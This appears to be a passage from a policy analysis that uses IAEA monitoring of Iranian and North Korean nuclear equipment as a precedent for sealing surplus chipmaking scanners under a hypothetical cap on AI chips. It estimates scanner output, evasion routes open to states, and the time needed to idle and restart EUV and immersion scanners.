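The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Three days later the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Blocked entrances might keep Iran from removing whatever is left in the underground halls, though Iran could clear the entrances. By early June 2026 inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

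On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The referral concerned the old uranium traces at undeclared sites, not the centrifuges in Hall B. According to a statement published by the UK government (2026), the Board was obliged to make the referral after its finding of June 2025 but had delayed it to give Iran more time. New sanctions were unlikely to follow, since Russia and China can veto them. Iran rejected the resolution's legal basis (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

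In its next report, of 13 November, the IAEA was more worried about another site, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attacks, and inspectors have never seen it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Grossi urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that Iran was still refusing access to the bombed sites on 19 November.

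As of November 2026, nobody outside Iran can say what is in Hall B. The last confirmed inventory was in February 2021, and more time has passed since then than the monitoring lasted. The machines may be intact, crushed, buried behind blocked entrances or somewhere else. Many were probably still in the hall when the bombing began, because Iran had better centrifuges and little use for old IR-1s, but this is a guess based on Iran's needs that inspectors have not verified.

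The stored machines could also matter more now than they did in 2024. If the strikes destroyed nearly all the installed centrifuges, a few hundred surviving IR-2ms or several thousand IR-1s could make up much of what Iran has left.

### North Korea in 2002 and 2008

North Korea had already ended IAEA monitoring in this way. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and inspectors monitored them with seals and cameras. About 8,000 spent fuel rods were also under seal, and the reprocessing plant could extract plutonium for weapons from them.

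The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and stopped deliveries of fuel oil. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would end the freeze. It began cutting seals and disabling cameras about ten days later, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave, which they did by the end of the year. The reactor had stood idle for eight years, but it was running again by late February 2003, about two months after North Korea broke the seals. North Korea later claimed that it had finished reprocessing the fuel rods by the end of June.

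The IAEA's Board reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. The monitoring had given governments early, clear warning, but they did not agree on how to respond.

Inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007 under a new agreement. In September 2008, North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant, during a dispute over verification and over North Korea's place on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. The inspectors finished removing them on 24 September, and North Korea said it would introduce nuclear material into the plant within a week. After the United States took North Korea off the list in October, North Korea let inspectors put the seals back. It had used the threat to end monitoring to seek a concession, as Iran did with its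 2020 law.

The arrangement lasted only until April 2009, when the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea expelled the inspectors again and announced on 25 April, less than two weeks later, that it had begun reprocessing. The reactor did not run again until the summer of 2013. North Korea needed another way to cool it, having blown up the cooling tower in 2008, and may also have been in no hurry to restart it.

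North Korea ended IAEA monitoring more abruptly than Iran did. It shut inspectors out of everything within weeks and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran stayed in the treaty and let inspectors see the working centrifuges in its enrichment plants for more than four years after it cut off the IAEA's record of the stored ones in Hall B.

### Detecting removal and preventing it

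Seals and cameras were only ever meant to detect the removal of a centrifuge. Preventing it depended on whether Iran thought removal was worth the consequences. An owner has reason to leave its machines in storage as long as

p × L > G,

where p is the chance that others find out, L is what the owner would then lose, and G is what it would gain by using the machines.

Monitoring raises p, the chance of detection, but in Hall B p was already close to 1, as the 2019 reinstallation had shown. Iran told inspectors in writing what it was going to do there and did not try to deceive them. What Iran stood to lose, L, was mainly sanctions relief, and the United States had taken most of that away in 2018. With L so much smaller, better cameras would have made no difference.

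This simple model leaves out the danger of attack, and an attack turned out to cause Iran's greatest loss. But it came six years after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits. Iran could not have known in 2019 or 2021 that it would come, and a distant, uncertain penalty deters less than a prompt one. The strikes may have removed more enrichment capacity than any agreement had, but they also ended the inspections that could have confirmed this. The IAEA also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade.

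The Board's formal criticism also led to losses of access. Iran ordered the cameras out in the same week as the Board's resolution of June 2022. It declared the Isfahan plant on the day of the Board's finding in June 2025, and ended the Cairo agreement on the day of the November resolution. Iran may have planned some of these steps in advance, but it clearly treated access as something it could withdraw in response to criticism. The Board could hardly have stayed silent to preserve access, since monitoring is of little use if governments ignore what inspectors find.

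Moving material out of the owner's reach, as Iran did with most of its low-enriched uranium in 2015, prevents its use more effectively than monitoring it. But even this only delayed Iran. By June 2025 it had enriched more than enough uranium to replace what it had shipped out, and its stockpile stood at 9,875 kilograms.

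## Which scanners would count as excess

An agreement to seal surplus scanners must define which ones are surplus. The Iranian deal allowed 5,060 centrifuges to keep enriching at Natanz and treated the rest as excess. A cap on AI chips would limit the number of chips, so negotiators would first have to work out how many scanners it takes to make them. The arithmetic is simple, but chipmakers keep some of the inputs secret, and others can change after the parties have signed.

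### From scanners to chips

Manufacturers rate a scanner in wafers per hour. In one pass, or exposure, the machine prints one pattern across a whole wafer, and an advanced chip needs many passes. Therefore

wafers a month = scanners × exposures an hour × share of time in use × hours a month ÷ exposures per wafer,

and multiplying by the number of good chips per wafer gives chips a month.

ASML's current main EUV scanner is the NXE:3800E. The *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025 rates it at 220 wafers an hour, although the chief executive says 230 in the same document. Both are the manufacturer's figures, and layers that need more light take longer to print. The closest published figure for the share of time in use is for High-NA EUV scanners, a newer type. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts their availability at nearly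 90 per cent. An available machine may still be waiting for wafers, so the example below assumes that scanners are in use 75 per cent of the time.

The number of EUV exposures per wafer is harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives nine for a 7-nanometre process and describes TSMC's 3-nanometre process as using EUV on only a handful of layers. The example uses an assumed figure of 20 to allow for newer processes that use EUV more heavily.

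A die is the piece of silicon cut from the wafer to make a chip. The example assumes a large processor die of 800 square millimetres, close to the most that a standard scanner can print in one exposure. A common approximation for the number of dies of area A on a wafer of diameter d is

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A).

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. The formula gives about 64 dies on a 300-millimetre wafer, and the example assumes that 40 of them work.

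| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures an hour | 220 | ASML's rating |
| Share of time in use | 75% | Assumption |
| Hours a month | 730 | Calendar average |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 20 | Assumption |
| Good chips per wafer | 40 | Assumption |

One EUV scanner can then process about 6,000 wafers a month, in theory enough for 240,000 chips a month or 2.9 million a year. That is more than Huawei's 2026 target, which the American Enterprise Institute puts at 1.6 million logic dies, the ones that do the calculating.

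A cap would also have to specify whether it counts dies or processors, because some AI processors combine two large dies in one package. If all of them did, the same scanner would supply only 1.45 million processors a year.

### What a cap of ten million chips would allow

The number of scanners allowed is the cap divided by one scanner's yearly output, and any others are excess. For a hypothetical cap of ten million chips a year, the result would be 3.5 scanners, or four in practice.

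ASML sold 42 standard EUV scanners in 2024 and 44 in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65, which would bring the three-year total to 151. The number in use must be higher, because ASML introduced this family of scanners in 2013 and about 95 per cent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still running. If the 151 printed only AI chips, the cap would make 147 of them excess.

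The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| | Cautious | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures an hour | 220 | 220 | 230 |
| Share of time in use | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Good chips per wafer | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| Chips per scanner a year | 1.2 million | 2.9 million | 9.1 million |
| Scanners needed for ten million chips | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Allowing nine scanners instead of two could defeat the cap, even though both numbers are small beside a stock of more than 151. If negotiators allowed nine on the cautious assumptions and the owner achieved the optimistic ones, it could print about 80 million chips a year, eight times the limit. The owner knows its own yields and exposure counts, and it would have a reason to give inspectors pessimistic figures. Even honest figures would go out of date, because yields usually rise as a factory gains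 experience with a process.

The limit would also be coarse, because one scanner in this example represents 29 per cent of the cap, whereas one extra centrifuge made almost no difference at Natanz. If several chipmakers shared the ten million chips, each would need a whole number of scanners, and rounding up for each could add millions of chips.

### Phone chips and memory

The other 147 scanners are also in use, printing memory and processors for phones and computers, and a chipmaker can move a scanner from one product to another.

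A hypothetical chipmaker has 60 EUV scanners, of which 20 print AI chips and 40 print phone chips. An agreement requires it to halve its AI output, so ten scanners become excess and inspectors seal them. If the company moved its other 50 scanners to AI chips, it would make five times as many as the agreement allows. Sealing the ten machines reduces its maximum AI output by only a sixth.

Switching would take some time, because the factory needs the right masks and ASML says turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months. But the products overlap enough to make switching realistic. ASML's chief executive said in a conference call that chipmakers were expanding 2-nanometre capacity for both high-performance computing and mobile devices, according to StatementDog's transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

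Negotiators could close the gap by sealing enough scanners that the rest could not exceed the cap even if they printed only AI chips. The imaginary company would then have ten scanners for all its products, and its phone business would largely disappear. Alternatively, negotiators could leave 50 running and have inspectors check what those scanners print. That would protect the phone business, but enforcement would depend mainly on the inspections, since the seals would only limit how far the company could exceed the cap.

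In the present market, no chipmaker would regard the ten machines as surplus. *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that standard EUV scanners are nearly sold out through 2027. A company that had to make fewer AI chips would probably use the spare scanners for something else. Sealing ten would also idle about $2 billion of equipment, at the reported price of $180 million to $200 million each.

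Memory makes the problem harder. AI processors need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Memory makers accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. An ASML executive told analysts in July that HBM and ordinary memory use the same DRAM, and that customers had recently shifted some production between the two as prices changed. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of a memory plant's output is for AI by counting its scanners.

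### Replacing EUV with DUV

Multiple patterning would let chipmakers replace some sealed EUV scanners with DUV immersion machines, at the cost of extra exposures. The number of DUV scanners needed to replace one EUV scanner is

(DUV exposures ÷ EUV exposures) × (EUV speed ÷ DUV speed) × (EUV yield ÷ DUV yield).

Tom's Hardware reports that a 7-nanometre process takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV and nine with EUV, and that a modern immersion scanner processes 295 wafers an hour. If both step counts cover the same layers and the yields are equal, about 2.8 DUV scanners can replace one EUV machine running at 220 wafers an hour. If multiple patterning halves the yield, the number rises to 5.6.

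The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese factories need only one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. That figure presumably covers the whole chip. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and only about a dozen of the most critical layers need extra exposures. Most of the other steps use DUV even in factories that have EUV.

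ASML sold or plans to sell about 390 immersion scanners from 2024 to 2026. At 2.8 immersion scanners per EUV machine, they could replace about 139 EUV machines for making 7-nanometre chips, nearly as many as the 151 it sold over the same period. Most of the 390 are used for other layers and products, so only part of this capacity would be available. But the capacity is large enough that an agreement covering only EUV would leave a major gap.

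China, which cannot buy EUV scanners, has the most reason to use that gap. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese firms probably acquired close to 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, enough to sustain several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. The institute wants tighter export controls, and its wafer estimate looks high. It assumes that each machine makes 2.4 million passes a year, a theoretical maximum that requires running at 275 wafers an hour without stopping. If the machines ran 75 per cent of the time and each wafer needed 92 to 116 immersion passes, 90 scanners would process 1.4 million to 1.8 million wafers a year. Factories can print some less demanding layers on other scanners, which would raise the figure.

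Even the lower number would be more than enough for a large AI programme. The institute cites yields as low as 20 per cent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. At that yield, with 64 dies per wafer, 1.4 million wafers would give about 18 million good dies, eleven times Huawei's target for 2026. This would require the scanners to print nothing else and the factories to have enough of every other machine.

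DUV chips would also complicate the cap. A cap that counts chips treats a weaker DUV chip the same as a stronger EUV chip, which discourages the use of DUV. If the cap counted computing power instead, a country could make many more of the weaker chips. CNAS argues that China could narrow its gap with the United States by doing this, though it would use more energy.

Negotiators would therefore have to include immersion scanners, and this would affect far more of the economy. These scanners print most of the layers in advanced chips, and factories also use DUV machines to make chips for cars and industrial equipment.

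### Upgrading the remaining scanners

The owner of a limited number of scanners has a strong reason to make each one faster. ASML sells upgrades that technicians install in the customer's factory. In 2025 it upgraded some NXE:3800E scanners already in use to the full 220 wafers an hour, compared with the 195 that Tom's Hardware reports for the machine as first shipped. The previous model, the NXE:3600D, runs at 160.

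Suppose an agreement left 100 scanners running, each exposing 160 wafers an hour, for a total of 16,000. If the owner replaced them with machines that exposed 220 an hour, the total would rise to 22,000 without changing the number of scanners. Inspectors would have to seal another 28 to bring the total below 16,000.

Later models will widen the difference. ASML plans to introduce the NXE:3800F, at 260 wafers an hour, in early 2027, and its roadmap includes later machines at 300, 330 and eventually 400 or more. Tom's Hardware calculates that going from 230 to 260 will add 21,600 exposures a month per scanner, again assuming continuous operation. If the scanner ran 75 per cent of the time, the gain would be about 16,000. A new immersion scanner is due to reach 330 wafers an hour.

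Limiting total exposures per hour would be safer than limiting the number of machines, much as analysts compare centrifuges by separative work instead of counting them. Inspectors would record each scanner's model and configuration, and an owner that wanted to upgrade one would first have to seal as much capacity elsewhere as the upgrade would add. A factory could still make 25 per cent more wafers with the same scanners at the same speed if engineers redesigned a process so that each wafer needed 16 EUV exposures instead of 20.

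### High-NA scanners and larger masks

High-NA EUV scanners have a numerical aperture of 0.55, which lets them print features 40 per cent smaller than standard EUV machines. ASML rates the current model, the EXE:5200B, at 175 wafers an hour, slower than the standard machine, but one High-NA exposure can sometimes replace two standard ones.

How many standard scanners one High-NA scanner can replace depends on the layer. If a layer needs one exposure on either machine, a High-NA scanner processes 80 per cent as many wafers an hour as a standard one. If the layer needs two exposures on a standard scanner but only one on a High-NA scanner, the standard scanner completes 110 wafers an hour and the High-NA scanner completes 175, or 59 per cent more.

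Large AI dies complicate this further. With today's 6-inch masks, a High-NA scanner exposes only half the usual area at a time. An 800-square-millimetre die doesn't fit, so the chipmaker must either arrange the design to suit the smaller area or print it in two halves and join them (stitching). Larger masks would remove this constraint.

金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, states that ASML, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in September to move from 6-inch to 12-inch masks. According to the announcement by ASML and TSMC (2026), however, those two companies set up the initiative and other High-NA users only expressed interest in joining. Intel describes the new format as 6 by 12 inches, twice the area of the current one.

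ASML's chief technology officer, Marco Pieters, said that the change could raise the throughput of High-NA machines by 40 per cent. If that applied to the EXE:5200B, it would process 245 wafers an hour instead of 175, making it faster than the present standard scanner even on layers that need only one exposure. The figure is a manufacturer's forecast. ASML and TSMC aim to have a pilot line for the masks by 2031 and to use them in production by 2033. A long agreement would still have to allow for the change, or owners could gain 40 per cent in output with the same number of scanners.

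Chipmakers can already use standard and High-NA EUV scanners in place of each other for some products. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both, with matching yields. If inspectors sealed a standard scanner, the company could move those layers to a High-NA machine. Both types would therefore have to count toward one limit, and someone would need to calculate a conversion rate between them for each process.

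### When memory or packaging sets the limit

The formula assumes that lithography for the processor is the bottleneck. An AI processor also needs memory, and a packaging plant has to join the two. Output is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

AI chips = min(processors printed, memory available, packaging capacity).

Suppose a country's scanners can print 15 million processors a year, but it has memory for only 10 million. Sealing a third of the scanners would not reduce output until the country got more memory. Other governments might still credit it with a concession, even though it had given up only capacity it couldn't use.

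The bottleneck in chip production shifts over time. ASML said in July that a shortage of DRAM had raised prices and prompted large investments in new factories, and that it expected its system sales to memory makers to grow by more than 75 per cent this year. A calculation based on today's bottleneck could be wrong within two or three years, so negotiators would need separate figures for processors, memory and packaging.

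A limit on EUV and immersion DUV scanners would not cover the scanners made for packaging. In 2025 ASML shipped the first XT:260, an advanced-packaging scanner that uses 365-nanometre light. ASML claims it is up to four times as productive as existing equipment.

Chipmakers can also sell chips from stockpiles, so sales don't reliably show how many scanners are running. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of the 800,000 AI processors that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 came from wafers that TSMC made and Huawei imported before American sanctions took effect. A chipmaker that expected an agreement could print extra processors in advance and package them after inspectors sealed its scanners. Inspectors would therefore have to count unfinished chips as well as scanners.

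### New scanners

Sealing old machines limits capacity only if new ones don't replace them. ASML plans to expand quickly:

| Scanners | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, standard EUV | 42 | 44 | 65 | 85 | 110 |
| ASML, immersion DUV | 129 | 131 | 130 | 169 | 220 |
| Chinese makers, immersion DUV | no figure | no figure | 5 | 20 | no figure |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are sales, and those from 2026 on are approximate plans or targets. ASML's figures for 2027 and 2028 assume its planned increases of 30 per cent a year, although in July it was still only investigating the second increase. The figures exclude High-NA machines, of which ASML sold two in 2024 and four in 2025. The expansion may be larger than planned, because ASML said in October that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to add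 more than 30 per cent in 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026).

Capacity grows faster than the number of machines because the new ones are quicker. ASML's finance chief told analysts that shipping 30 per cent more EUV scanners in 2027 would add about 45 per cent more wafer capacity than this year's shipments.

The time it takes for new machines to cancel out a seal is

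replacement time = sealed capacity ÷ new capacity added each year.

If inspectors sealed 50 of the older NXE:3600D scanners, they would take 8,000 wafer exposures an hour out of use. The 85 machines planned for 2027 would add 18,700 even at 220 wafers an hour each, so they would replace the sealed capacity in about five months. If inspectors sealed all 151 scanners sold since the start of 2024, ASML could make up for them in less than two years, because it could deliver another 195 by the end of 2028. Iran's new centrifuges overtook its stored ones in the same way, but more slowly.

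An agreement would therefore have to stop deliveries, seal new scanners on arrival, or require the buyer to seal equal capacity for each machine it installed. The last rule would preserve the limit while letting chipmakers modernise. A factory that received one NXE:3800F, for example, would have to seal capacity equal to 1.6 of the 160-wafer machines.

Such a rule would be easiest to enforce for EUV scanners, because ASML is the only producer and makes few of them. It sold 17 standard machines in the third quarter of 2026. Inspectors could count each one as it left the factory and compare ASML's records with its customers'.

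Immersion DUV has more suppliers. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share of shipments at 90 per cent, which implies about 14 machines from other makers in 2024. Nikon of Japan probably made most of them. The Chinese figures in the table are the targets of a state-backed programme, as reported in TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). Twenty machines a year would be far fewer than the 95 DUV systems of all kinds that China imported in 2025, but export controls cannot easily reach their producer. A proposed American law would also give Chinese makers more reason to expand, because it would end most of ASML's sales to China.

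Used scanners would need tracking too. ASML sold 25 refurbished or used lithography systems in the first three quarters of 2026, and owners often sell machines they no longer need. Without tracking, a scanner that one country counted as retired could end up printing chips in another.

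## What idling and restarting a scanner involves

Once an owner decides to break the seals on its excess scanners, a cap on output lasts only as long as it takes to get them printing again. Inspectors' reports give dates for many of the steps Iran took to bring its centrifuges back into use. There is no similar record for scanners, because chipmakers try never to stop them, and no company appears to have published a restart time for a stored one. Any estimate has to be based on how the parts work and on the few stoppages and installations that companies have described.

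### Four idle states

| State | What the crew does | What the machine still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Powered and waiting | Stops feeding in wafers but leaves every system on | All its normal utilities, at lower power |
| Powered down in place | Switches off the light source and stages, leaving fluids and gases inside | Cooling water, temperature control, and vacuum pumps or purge gas |
| Drained and purged in place | Removes any tin, hydrogen, water and laser gas, then fills the machine with dry nitrogen | A trickle of nitrogen and a clean room at a steady temperature |
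| Dismantled and crated | Separates the machine into modules and packs them in dry, airtight containers | A dry, heated store |

These are working definitions, not industry terms. All four assume the crew shuts the machine down in the right order. A sudden power cut is worse, because pumps, heaters and cooling can all stop at once while the tin is still molten.

### Preserving an EUV scanner

The light source needs the most attention. Its droplet generator melts tin and forces it through a very fine nozzle. The droplets are 30 micrometres across, according to VerWey's paper on the history of EUV. Tin melts at 232°C, so the heaters must stay on while the scanner is idle, or the tin will solidify and may block the nozzle. Crews already replace droplet generators in normal service, so the simplest remedy would probably be to fit a new one, and an owner who planned to restart quickly would keep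 spares.

Some of the tin from the exploding droplets lands on the collector, the curved mirror that gathers the light. While the source runs, hydrogen reacts with these deposits to form a gas that the pumps remove. A crew should clean the collector before draining the machine, since air would oxidise the remaining tin and probably make it harder to remove.

The drive laser, which fires at the droplets, comes from Trumpf of Germany, according to VerWey. It amplifies infrared light in a gas mixture containing carbon dioxide and needs a lot of cooling water. Standing water corrodes pipes and lets bacteria grow, so the crew has to keep the water circulating or drain and dry the pipes.

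Pumps keep the light path at low pressure, with a little hydrogen in it. If they stop and air leaks in, a thin film of water forms on every surface inside and comes off slowly when pumping resumes. Filling the machine with dry nitrogen at slightly above room pressure prevents most of this, because any leak then lets nitrogen out instead of air in.

The mirrors, made by Zeiss, are the hardest parts to replace. They consist of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon a few nanometres thick, and even a perfect one reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. Small losses compound. If each of m mirrors loses a fraction f of its reflectivity, the share of the original light that still reaches the wafer is

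(1 − f)^m.

If each of the scanner's 11 mirrors lost 1 per cent of its reflectivity, the scanner would have about 10 per cent less light, and layers whose printing speed is limited by light would take correspondingly longer to print. But the mirrors may become less contaminated in storage than in use, because EUV light causes much of the contamination by breaking up stray molecules on their surfaces.

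The stages that carry the wafer and the mask float on magnetic fields, and sensors track their position to within about a nanometre. The stages should survive storage well if the crew locks them in place. Large changes in temperature will ruin their calibration, which the crew would have to measure again at restart.

### Preserving an immersion scanner

An immersion DUV scanner gets its light from an argon fluoride laser and has no molten tin, hydrogen or large vacuum vessel. Fluorine in the laser gas reacts with the metal of the laser chamber, so the gas degrades even when the laser is off. The crew can refresh the gas from time to time during a short wait, but for longer storage they would pump out the fluorine and refill the chamber with an inert gas.

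The lens is a column of glass and crystal elements. A steady flow of clean, dry gas keeps moisture and organic vapours away from them, because ultraviolet light can turn such vapours into a haze on the surface. The gas has to keep flowing unless the scanner is crated, in which case airtight packaging protects the lens instead.

The water that fills the gap between lens and wafer is extremely pure and has to keep moving. If it stands still, bacteria grow in the pipes, and drying droplets leave deposits on the last lens element. A crew powering the scanner down for more than a few days would probably drain and dry the water system, even if it left everything else filled. It would have to do the same before crating the machine, because water left in a pipe could freeze in transit and crack it.

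### What upkeep would cost

Electricity is the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose an EUV scanner draws about one megawatt in production, or 8.76 million kilowatt-hours over a year. At the price used in TrendForce's *TSMC’s EUV Program Cuts Peak Power 44%* (2025), NT$3.78 or about 12 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $1 million a year. TSMC says it has cut the instantaneous power use of its EUV scanners by 44 per cent. If a waiting scanner sustained that reduction, its electricity would cost about $580,000 a year, and a drained scanner would use far less.

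Even the higher sum is about half of one per cent of the price of a standard EUV scanner. Maintenance staff and clean-room space would add to it, but the main cost of idling is lost production. ASML tells customers that downtime can cost them thousands of euros a minute. At €2,000 a minute, a year of downtime would cost more than €1 billion, several times the price of the machine. That rate fits an unexpected stop, when wafers pile up, and overstates the cost of a planned one. Still, it suggests that the electricity bill would matter little to an owner who objected to storage.

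Crating a scanner saves power but takes labour. If reinstalling one scanner took 50 people five months at $15,000 each a month, it would cost $3.75 million, more than six years of electricity for an idle scanner left powered on. An owner that expected to use a scanner again soon would have little reason to crate it, so an agreement meant to secure the longer delay would have to require crating.

### Restarting a drained scanner

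No published source gives times for these steps, so every figure in the table is an estimate. The estimates assume less than a year in storage, an experienced crew, spare parts on site and help from ASML.

| Step | EUV, days | Immersion DUV, days |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect and test utilities | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| Pump down or purge | 2–7 | 1–2 |
| Start the light source | 2–7 | 1–2 |
| Align the machine and let temperatures settle | 2–5 | 2–4 |
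| Calibrate on test wafers | 3–7 | 2–5 |
| Requalify for production | 7–28 | 7–14 |
| Total | 17–57 | 14–29 |

To restart a scanner, the crew first restores electricity, cooling water and gases. On an EUV machine, the crew must also check the hydrogen lines for leaks and test the exhaust treatment equipment, because hydrogen burns easily.

Pumping out the air takes little time, but getting rid of the water takes much longer. In a typical vacuum system the pressure due to water vapour falls roughly in inverse proportion to the pumping time. If p₁ is the pressure after one hour, then after t hours

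p(t) ≈ p₁ ÷ t.

If the pressure after the first hour of pumping is 100 times the limit, the crew must pump for about 100 hours, or four days. If dry nitrogen has kept the inside dry and the pressure after the first hour is only 20 times the limit, 20 hours is enough. Warming the walls speeds this up, but the crew can't heat the mirrors and sensors much.

To start the EUV source, the crew heats the tin, starts a steady stream of droplets and times the laser to hit them. The droplets arrive at 50,000 a second, or one every 20 microseconds. On an immersion machine, starting the light source mostly means refilling the laser with fresh gas and checking its power and wavelength.

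Alignment restores the relative positions of mask, optics and wafer. It has to wait for temperatures to settle, since metal parts expand as they warm. A part that starts D₀ degrees away from its working temperature will after t hours still be off by

D(t) = D₀ × e^(−t/τ),

where τ is a time constant that depends on its mass and on how well it exchanges heat. Suppose a frame starts two degrees off and must come within two thousandths of a degree. It needs about 6.9 time constants, so with τ at six hours the crew waits 41 hours. As with leak testing in a centrifuge cascade, extra workers make almost no difference.

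Calibration starts with the first exposure. The crew prints patterns on test wafers, measures their focus, line width and position, corrects the settings and prints again. The steps before the first exposure add up to 7 to 22 days for EUV and 5 to 10 days for immersion DUV. These totals may be too long because some steps overlap, such as warming up a frame while the pumps run.

### From first exposure to normal yield

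A restarted scanner that can print a pattern may still be weeks away from useful production. Each layer of a chip has to line up with the layers beneath it to within a few nanometres, and the restarted scanner may have small distortions that the factory's other scanners don't share. Requalification is the set of tests that show the scanner again prints within the limits of a production process.

Factories do this layer by layer. The Next Web's *ASML’s $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors* describes Intel's interchangeable 18A layers as "dual-qualified", meaning that Intel approved each one for both types of EUV scanner. If one layer takes a week, a factory with other EUV scanners running could give a restarted machine a single layer and have it producing within a week of calibration. If every EUV scanner in the factory had been under seal and the process needed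 20 exposures, one team would need 20 weeks to work through them in turn. The EUV range in the table allows for one to four layers.

An owner in a hurry could skip much of this and accept more faulty chips. A simple model relates yield to the area A of the die and the density D of serious defects:

yield = e^(−A × D).

The earlier example had 40 good dies out of 64, a yield of 62.5 per cent. Doubling the defect density squares the yield, cutting it to 39 per cent, or 25 good dies. A commercial chipmaker would stop production to find the cause, but a government breaking an agreement might not, especially since SMIC reportedly tolerates yields as low as 20 per cent on its most advanced process. Without requalification, an EUV scanner could begin printing poor but saleable wafers 10 to 29 days after work started, and an immersion scanner could do so after 7 to 15 days.

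The extra chips could arrive months after the scanner is back in production, because a wafer can spend up to six months in the factory, according to ASML. Other governments can't count on the full six months, because the owner could stockpile wafers that lack only a few layers and put those through the restarted scanner first.

### Reinstalling a crated scanner

Shipping an EUV scanner to a customer takes 20 lorries and three cargo planes. According to VerWey, the machine contains 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts and two kilometres of hose. Flying the crates takes days, but reassembling the scanner takes months, as Intel's latest High-NA scanner shows.

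On 23 July 2025, van Gerven reported that ASML had shipped the first EXE:5200B and that a customer, "almost certainly" Intel, was installing it (*ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, 2025). On 16 December, van Gerven reported that Intel had finished acceptance testing, in which the customer checks that a new machine meets the contract for performance, accuracy and speed (*Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*, 2025). The reports are 146 days apart, but the time between the events may differ by some weeks because neither report gives their exact dates.

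Five months is probably too long for a standard EUV scanner returning to its old factory, because the EXE:5200B was the first of its model and crews have installed the standard type many times. But a stored machine could take longer to set up than a new one, because its seals and hoses have aged and its spare parts may no longer be in production. Intel's next process, 14A, was due to enter risk production, the trial manufacture of real chips, in 2027, but most of that extra year is for developing the process. Intel was using High-NA scanners in volume production on its existing 18A process in 2026, according to ASML. By then its High-NA machines had processed more than a million wafers, including those for certification, testing and research.

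Owners could save time by skipping tests. ASML normally tests a scanner at its own factory before the customer tests it again. AnandTech's *TSMC and ASML* reports that in 2022 ASML planned to deliver 15 of that year's 55 EUV scanners as "fast shipments", with final testing and formal acceptance at the customer's site. A crated scanner returning to the chip plant where it was used would also bypass ASML's factory.

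Older DUV scanners routinely move between factories. Since 1997, ASML has bought back PAS 5500 machines, refurbished them and sold them to new users. It now also sells refurbished early models from its NXT line, which are immersion scanners. Powers (2023), in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, says ASML's machines last long because crews can repair, refurbish and repurpose them. Dismantling therefore doesn't prevent reuse, at least for DUV scanners. These accounts don't include how long a machine spent in crates or how long it took to return to production. ASML also refurbishes the machines before reselling them, which a sealed store would not allow.

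### What known stoppages show

In September 2022 the *Economic Daily News*, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that TSMC had shut down four EUV scanners because large customers had cut their orders. TSMC declined to comment but said its capacity was full until the end of the year, according to the Taipei Times (2022). If the report is true, the shutdown would be the closest commercial parallel to sealed storage, but nobody confirmed it, and the report gives no restart time.

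TSMC has described a much shorter kind of idling. In September 2025 it began introducing a power-saving system for EUV scanners at three of its factories, and it planned to extend the system to all its EUV scanners by the end of that year. The system takes its cues from the factory's automation and production needs. According to TSMC (2025), a pilot cut instantaneous power by 44 per cent and was expected to save 8 per cent of a scanner's yearly energy. If the lower power applies only while a scanner is waiting, then

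share of time in saving mode = 8 ÷ 44 = 18 per cent.

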